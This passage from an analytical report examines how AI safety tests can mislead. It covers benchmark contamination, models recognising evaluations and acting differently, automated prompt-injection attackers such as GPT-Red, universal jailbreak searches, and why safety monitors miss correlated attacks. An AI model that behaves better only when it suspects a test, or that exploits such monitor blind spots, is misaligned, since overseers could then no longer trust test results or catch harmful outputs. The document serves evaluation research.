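A model could do well on a fixed test because its developer trained it on the same prompts or close copies. This would lower the ASR on the fixed test more than on fresh attacks, widening the gap. Public benchmarks are easy to train on, even by accident, and some are very repetitive. Souly and colleagues count 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts.

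The evidence that this happens is indirect. Souly and colleagues found that attack strings from GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, and they suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such strings. CAISI's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks but not new ones, fits the same explanation. But both results could also mean that the newer models were simply more robust and the new attacks were better. R2D2 is the clearest case, since its designers trained it on GCG attacks and it then resisted GCG far better than other attacks.

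A direct test for overlap between the benchmark and the training data would compare two matched sets of prompts on the same model, one public before training and the other written afterwards and kept private. If the ASR were much lower on the public set, overlap would be the most likely reason. Developers could go further by searching their own training data for the benchmark's prompts and training a second model without them.

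### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike a judge's errors, this changes the model's behaviour. It is a particular problem for tests of an intervention, because training may teach the model to recognise tests instead of to behave well.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use and 1% of the time when it recognises a test. Before the intervention it recognises 20% of test scenarios, and afterwards it recognises 90%. The measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 1.9%, although the rate in ordinary use is still 10%. OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered this problem in 2025 when they trained models not to take covert actions against their instructions. Covert actions became much rarer in the test scenarios, but the researchers found evidence that the models' awareness of being tested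 explained part of the fall.

Experiments can change whether a model believes it is being tested without changing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a recognisable marker more often when it takes a prompt to be a test. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. A line about deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test. Telling a model that it is in real use may therefore not prevent evaluation awareness.

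Suspecting a test could make a model behave more safely or less safely. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model's belief that a user is testing its capabilities from its belief that the user is testing whether it will refuse, and links the first belief to compliance. A model that takes a familiar benchmark prompt for a safety test may refuse it more readily than it would refuse a real user, so the benchmark result would overstate its safety. If a live attack resembles an exam question, the same model may be more willing to answer. But a long series of obvious attacks could also make the model suspect a safety test, and then the live result would overstate its safety.

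Reading what a model writes can't settle whether it recognised a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how often a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or believed that it was in a safety evaluation designed to get it to do something harmful. The model did not often express this belief, though it was more certain on tasks about safety research and when it answered without reasoning first. This result is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests.

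### How the features compare

The table lists how each feature affects the result and how good the evidence is. The effect sizes come from different models and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of which features matter most.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written for the target model | Raises the ASR a lot (11% to 81% in one test) | Good: the attacks worked on held-out tasks, but their writers' skill may explain part of the rise |
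| Attacker sees earlier responses | Raises the ASR a lot (0 of 36 battles to 13 of 36) | Good but small: a controlled experiment on three scenarios |
| Same attack repeated | Raises the ASR (57% to 80% after 25 attempts) | Strong, though the size depends on how much the cases vary |
| More turns in one conversation | Can raise or lower the ASR | Mixed: most comparisons also change the attack method |
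| Optimised wording | Raises danger scores, sometimes a lot (0.09 to 0.79) | Moderate: the optimisers aimed at the judge that measured them |
| More skilled attacker | Raises the ASR | Strong on average, with clear exceptions |
| Different scenarios | Can make the same intervention look complete or useless | Good: 45 battles per scenario with and without the intervention |
| Judge errors | Can create a gap or hide one | Strong: researchers changed the judge and kept the responses |
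| Details of the attack software | Changed one attack's ASR by 14 points; bugs tend to hide a gap | Moderate: detailed results for one attack |
| Overlap with safety training | Probably lowers the ASR on fixed tests and widens the gap | Indirect |
| Evaluation awareness | Can widen or narrow the gap | Good that it changes behaviour, weak on how much of the gap it explains |

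## Released models tested by several bodies

Controlled experiments can isolate one feature of a test, but most use small samples and invented scenarios. Some released models have been tested by both their developer and several outside bodies. These tests differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most, but they are closer to the decisions that developers and customers have to make. The best-documented case is GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a three-model family that OpenAI released in July 2026.

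### Prompt injection

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 family on known prompt injections in connectors, the functions through which a model reads services such as Gmail. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol had a perfect score of 1.000. GPT-5.1 had scored 0.649, but GPT-5.5 had already reached 1.000, so the test could not show any improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Sol scored 0.910 on stronger attacks in a similar format, aimed at web search and function calls.

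OpenAI also built a live attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of other models while they learned to defend themselves. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and a defender earned one for resisting the injection and finishing its task. GPT-Red could change only one thing that the defender read, such as a search result or a file, but it could test an attack on the defender, read the result and revise the attack before submitting it. It sometimes saw everything the defender had written and the defender's token probabilities.

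OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the attacker GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on Dziemian and colleagues' contest, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red rarely succeeded against Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures OpenAI added to the system card in August. About 0.05% of attempts worked when GPT-Red wrote to Sol as a user, and 3.77% when it planted text in content Sol was reading. The table compares the second figure with other tests of planted text. It shows OpenAI's scores as attack success rates (ASRs), calculated by subtracting each score from one. The Gray Swan results come from Schneier on Security.

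| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known injections in connectors | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Stronger injections in search and function calls | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

The rows use different denominators, so the rates in one row don't contradict those in another. The models' rankings are harder to reconcile. Luna, the cheapest of the three, did best against GPT-Red and worst on Gray Swan's benchmark, with an ASR more than twice Sol's. The differences under GPT-Red are small and could be due to chance, but a customer who relied on that test would not have learned of Luna's weakness on Gray Swan's benchmark.

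The comparison with the previous model is more worrying. GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5, so its low success rate against Sol looks like a large improvement. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, the ASR within 15 attempts barely fell, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for Sol.

A likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then used GPT-Red to test it. As with R2D2, training against one attacker may have protected the model much less from others. GPT-Red's record against earlier models is therefore a poor guide to interpreting its failure against Sol.

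Wallace and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing GPT-5.6 on attacks they had kept out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back some datasets and all the agentic coding tasks. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% in all of these tests and reached 89% in the best one. The training therefore helped with attacks and tasks the model had not seen, although between 11% and almost half of the attacks still worked, depending on the test. These success rates are far above 3.77% partly because Wallace and colleagues selected some of the attacks for their strength, whereas the 3.77% includes all of GPT-Red's failed attempts.

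They also replayed human attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. None worked on GPT-5.6, and the one recorded success was a grading error. By contrast, a single attempt from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. Both tests used saved attacks, so a live attacker's ability to adapt can't explain the difference. The choice of attacks might, because attacks that had beaten weak models in the contest almost never worked on strong ones. The software that runs the agent could also matter. Running both sets of attacks in the same software would separate these explanations.

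### The model and the system around it

Most of those injection tests measured the model's own resistance. Someone who uses Sol through ChatGPT to get help with a cyberattack faces several other safeguards. OpenAI describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations and pause an answer if they detect harmful content. A fast classifier checks every conversation and passes those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a "safety reasoner", a slower language model that can block the response. OpenAI can review or suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems.

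OpenAI's main jailbreak test attacks the model without most of the product's safeguards, so a failure there doesn't show that the product would fail. The attacker adapts and escalates over the course of a conversation. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive" because it is still changing the test, and because at a large attack budget a single mistake by the judge can count against the model.

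Outside testers sometimes remove safeguards on purpose. OpenAI explains that the UK AI Security Institute turned off Sol's cyber classifiers when testing what the model could do on simulated computer networks. That is the right way to measure capability, but a successful attack in such a test is not evidence that a customer could get the same help.

Results from fixed tests of the bare model were mixed. On cybersecurity requests, 98.1% of Sol's answers to prompts from real traffic were acceptable, as were 99.8% of its answers to synthetic ones. Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on severe biology requests (94.3% versus 95.8%) but answered more of the harmless biology requests (98.9% versus 91.7%).

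OpenAI then tested the monitors on a fixed set of high-risk conversations. The measure is recall, the share of dangerous examples that the monitors flag:

| Recall on the fixed set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Response | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI made this set difficult by including borderline cases and conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, so the monitors may well catch a larger share of ordinary misuse. If the overall figure counts an example as caught when either check flags it, the table also suggests that the two checks tend to miss the same examples. If their errors were independent, the two cybersecurity checks would together catch 1 − 0.251 × 0.202, or about 95%. They caught 80.6%, less than one point more than the response check alone.

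Recall alone doesn't measure how much legitimate work the monitors interrupt. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users. Blocking more can reduce the ASR on a fixed test and under live attack, but it may also block legitimate questions from security researchers.

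OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on processors equivalent to an Nvidia A100. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

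The 0% applies only to that jailbreak. After OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, rerunning the same attack was a fixed test that was easy to pass. A new search against the improved system would better measure how hard the next jailbreak is to find.

### Two outside verdicts on Sol

FAR.AI, which had earlier broken DeepSeek's model with an old jailbreak from social media, tested Sol and three other leading models under identical conditions. It split known jailbreaks into their basic techniques and used software to recombine them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

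FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol or for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. These figures measure the computing needed for the search, not a jailbreak's sale price.

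This test was much broader than a list of plain harmful requests, but closer to a fixed test than to a live one. FAR.AI used roughly 1,500 combined attacks, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. FAR.AI sometimes chose the combinations at random and sometimes let an expert favour techniques that seemed likely to work. Gleave says FAR.AI deliberately left out harder attacks that respond to each refusal. If the 1,500 combinations were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.2% on the share that are universal against Sol. But the combinations share many techniques, so the real limit is higher, and it doesn't cover attacks built from other techniques.

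By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each of its several rounds of testing Sol, often within hours, according to OpenAI. The institute reported each jailbreak so that OpenAI could improve the safeguards before the next round. Some jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and they appeared to preserve the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive hacking.

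The long tasks are important because a monitor has many chances to stop each one. If it missed each dangerous step independently 19.4% of the time, as a recall of 80.6% might suggest, it would miss ten in a row about once in 13 million tasks. The institute's jailbreaks must have caused misses that were far from independent. An attacker can get past all ten checks by finding one way of writing that the monitors consistently fail to recognise.

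The monitors' recall on the fixed test was lower in cybersecurity than in biology, which correctly indicated that cybersecurity was a weak area. But 80.6% would have been a bad estimate of the chance of stopping an expert, and OpenAI's much larger automated search had not found a jailbreak that completed more than a tenth of the tasks.

### How much the institute's access explains

Unlike a customer, the institute could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of its policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A customer whose request fails may not know whether the model refused or a classifier intervened, let alone why. An attacker with the institute's access can work on one safeguard at a time and keep the changes that help, which probably explains much of the institute's speed.

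It is less likely to explain why the jailbreaks existed at all. An attacker can use a universal jailbreak that someone else found without seeing the classifiers' labels. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues' automated attack, described earlier, produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters without privileged information about them. An ordinary attacker might therefore find a similar jailbreak for Sol with more time, although failed attempts could get the attacker's accounts suspended first.

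Skill and feedback probably also contributed to the different results. The institute's team adapts its attacks and has specialised in this work for years. FAR.AI reports that, on some models, an expert who learned from successful attacks increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. That comparison doesn't depend on access to a monitor's reasoning, so it suggests that FAR.AI's main test would have understated the risk from experts even if all testers had the same access.

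The two bodies may also have tested different versions of the system. OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported by the time Sol launched, and FAR.AI published its results almost three weeks after the launch. If FAR.AI tested the final version, the fixes might have removed some of the weaknesses it would otherwise have found. The institute still expected further testing to produce similar jailbreaks.

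Results from four private red-teaming organisations might have helped to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The organisations tested the system for more than a month and could also see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. OpenAI states that it fixed all the problems they found before launch, but it doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each took. A clearer experiment would randomly divide equally skilled testers into two groups, give only one group the extra information, and compare how many hours each needed to find a universal jailbreak in the same version.

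The results from FAR.AI and the institute are compatible by the standard used for other apparent conflicts. FAR.AI's test supports the claim that an attacker with few resources can't break Sol by recombining well-known techniques. The institute's test refutes the broader claim that Sol has no universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI doesn't make. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor that doesn't certify any model as secure.

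### Claude Fable 5

FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 could be misread in the same way, and an earlier bypass of that model had much larger consequences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by turning off both models for all customers.

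The published evidence about the bypass is thin. F5 (2026), a security company, reports that Fable 5 pointed out a few software vulnerabilities that were already public and once wrote code demonstrating an attack on one of them. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source at Anthropic who said an earlier phone call had also given no details beyond a "national security threat".

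Anthropic did not deny that the bypass worked. It argued that a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, of a kind that affects every deployed model, did not justify recalling a product. Whether that is right depends on what the bypass let attackers do that they couldn't do already. Finding known vulnerabilities is less alarming than finding new ones, but outsiders can't settle the question because neither the success rate nor the quality of the exploit code is clear from these accounts.

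The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day with a new classifier. F5 reports that the classifier blocked the known technique in more than 99% of Anthropic's tests and also flagged some legitimate coding requests. Like the 0% for OpenAI's patched jailbreak, this figure measures protection against one attack that the developer already knew about.

FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't contradict the Amazon result. A technique can get a few harmful answers without working on three quarters of the requests in a domain, as a universal jailbreak must. FAR.AI also published its results after Anthropic had added the classifier. Franco's tree search is compatible with FAR.AI's result too, because it counted individual requests and succeeded on only about 5% of them. These isolated successes matter to a customer who wants no harmful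 answers, while a government worried about long criminal projects may care more about universal jailbreaks. In this case, however, the government acted on a narrower jailbreak.

### Estimating failures in ordinary use

To estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, which none of these attacks measures, OpenAI uses what it calls deployment simulation. It takes past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removes the last response and has Sol write a new one. Another program then labels any new responses that violate OpenAI's policies. The prompts come from real users, so they represent everyday traffic far better than HarmBench does.

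The simulation predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from Sol would violate the policy on harassment. OpenAI found only two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories. If none of ten categories had really changed, one would still appear significant on average, so either result could be a false alarm.

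To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually written. The median error was a factor of 1.2, which would put the harassment estimate between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. Half of the categories had larger errors, and these were mostly the rarer categories. The method is still much more precise than a small fixed test could be.

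The check shows that the method can reproduce a known model's behaviour on known traffic. Predicting a new model's behaviour is harder, because people may use it differently. OpenAI couldn't properly check its pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method too much.

We can learn little about attackers from deployment simulation. The users in these conversations were trying to get something from GPT-5.5, and the simulation replaces only the last response with Sol's, so nobody can react to what Sol writes. A jailbreak that someone develops after Sol's release can't appear in older conversations. OpenAI also excludes users who have not agreed to let it use their data, and a careful attacker would not agree. Even without that exclusion, a few dangerous users among hundreds of millions would hardly change an average.

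The opposite mistake is also possible, because a live test can find failures that ordinary users rarely encounter. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated Sol for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, compares it with the GPT-5.5 version that it replaced:

| Self-harm test | Unsafe responses, GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Unsafe responses, Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversations | 6.3% | 6.6% |
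| Simulated users who react to the model | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The fixed test showed almost no change, while the rate with simulated users tripled. OpenAI then looked for the problem in experiments with real users and saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. The simulated users may have pushed the model in ways real people rarely do, or the experiments may have been too small or too short to detect a rare failure. OpenAI decided to keep monitoring and investigate the disagreement. This seems right, since a failure that appears only in long and difficult conversations could affect few users and still do serious harm.

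### Rankings

People often use safety tests to choose between models, and for this purpose the order matters more than the exact rates. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, compared the order of models on an established set of fixed tests with their order on newly written prompts. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models:

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and D is the number in the opposite order. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For overall safety scores, tau was −0.016. The two rankings therefore agreed on about 49% of pairs, no better than tossing a coin.

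A language model wrote the new prompts, which are harmful requests based on documented incidents involving AI. The program kept requests that differed from the old tests and from one another, and gave the most weight to those on which a panel of models disagreed. It did not revise them in response to the models in the final comparison. SSP-Bench is therefore a new fixed test rather than a live adversarial one, although Deniz and colleagues call it dynamic. The table shows some of their results for each model, including how often it answered harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

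| Model | Safe responses, old tests | Safe responses, new prompts | Harmless requests answered, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% | 100.0% |

The new prompts separated the models much better, with a gap of 47.7 percentage points between the safest and least safe model, compared with 14.1 on the old tests. Some of the wider gap is by design, because the program favoured prompts on which models disagree. The last column also makes it hard to call any of these models the safest overall. Claude 3.5 refused about a third of the harmless requests, while Gemini 3 answered all of them but was the least reliable of the five at refusing harmful ones.

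Most of the disagreement between the rankings comes from two of the nine tests averaged in the old score. Those two measured whether a model's output contains harmful language, and they tend to favour models that write more. The other seven measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, so models that refuse readily do well on them. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, tau rose from −0.016 to 0.670, which means the rankings agreed on about 84% of pairs of models.

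Chance variation in SSP-Bench is too small to explain the remaining 16%. When Deniz and colleagues generated the benchmark three times, the rankings from different runs disagreed on only about 3% of pairs. Fresh wording, better-chosen prompts or training on the old tests could explain the rest. The result is therefore good evidence that averaging unlike tests can hide a useful ranking, but much weaker evidence that fixed refusal tests are useless.

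Deniz and colleagues also found a negative correlation within HELM Safety, the suite described earlier, and argue that mixing unlike tests is a general problem. Their figures support this only partly. On ten models that both suites covered, HELM's overall score had a tau of 0.600 with the new prompts. If mixing were the problem, using only HELM's refusal tests should have raised tau, because this removes XSTest, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Instead, tau fell to 0.511. That is a difference of only two of the 45 pairs of models, which could easily be chance. The older suite that gave −0.016 had a tau of 0.467 on those ten models, so the near-zero result seems to depend partly on which models the comparison includes.

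Buyers have only weak evidence for assuming that a more capable model is harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attack in a competition run with Gray Swan. In a linear fit, exam scores accounted for 9.7% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. More capable models did slightly better, but a model's exam score would be little help in predicting how well it resists attack.

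Davies's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. He attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. But the team had broken every model it had tested, and the time varied greatly even for a single model. On one, it took about 5 hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful requests. A single ranking could put that model near the top or the bottom depending on which requests it used. Davies considers time a rough measure, since it also depends on the attackers and the tricks they already know.

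Two indexes from December 2026 approach this problem differently. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public benchmarks with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The index gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. This prevents a model from winning by refusing everything, but very different models can get the same score. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3%, the same as a model that refused 90% and answered 88%. A hospital and a cybersecurity company might reasonably choose differently between the two.

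Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where extra filters may be active, and runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. It is therefore comparing whole systems with bare models. This is a fair way to compare what a motivated user could get from each, because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to install a filter, but it is a poor way to find out which developer trained the safer model. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks, so for now a high score mainly shows resistance to familiar ones.

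Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results by hazard and from its public contests. As with ART, the benchmark prompts are private and many of the attacks come from the contests. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a live contest in November 2026, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

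Reporting results separately avoids the mixing that affected the older safety scores, but a success rate for one attempt doesn't show how often attackers succeed over many. An attack success rate (ASR) of 1.4% could become anything from 1.4% to about 76% after a hundred attempts, depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty. Two models could therefore swap ranks when attackers can keep trying. This makes Gray Swan's prompt-injection results for 15 attempts more useful.
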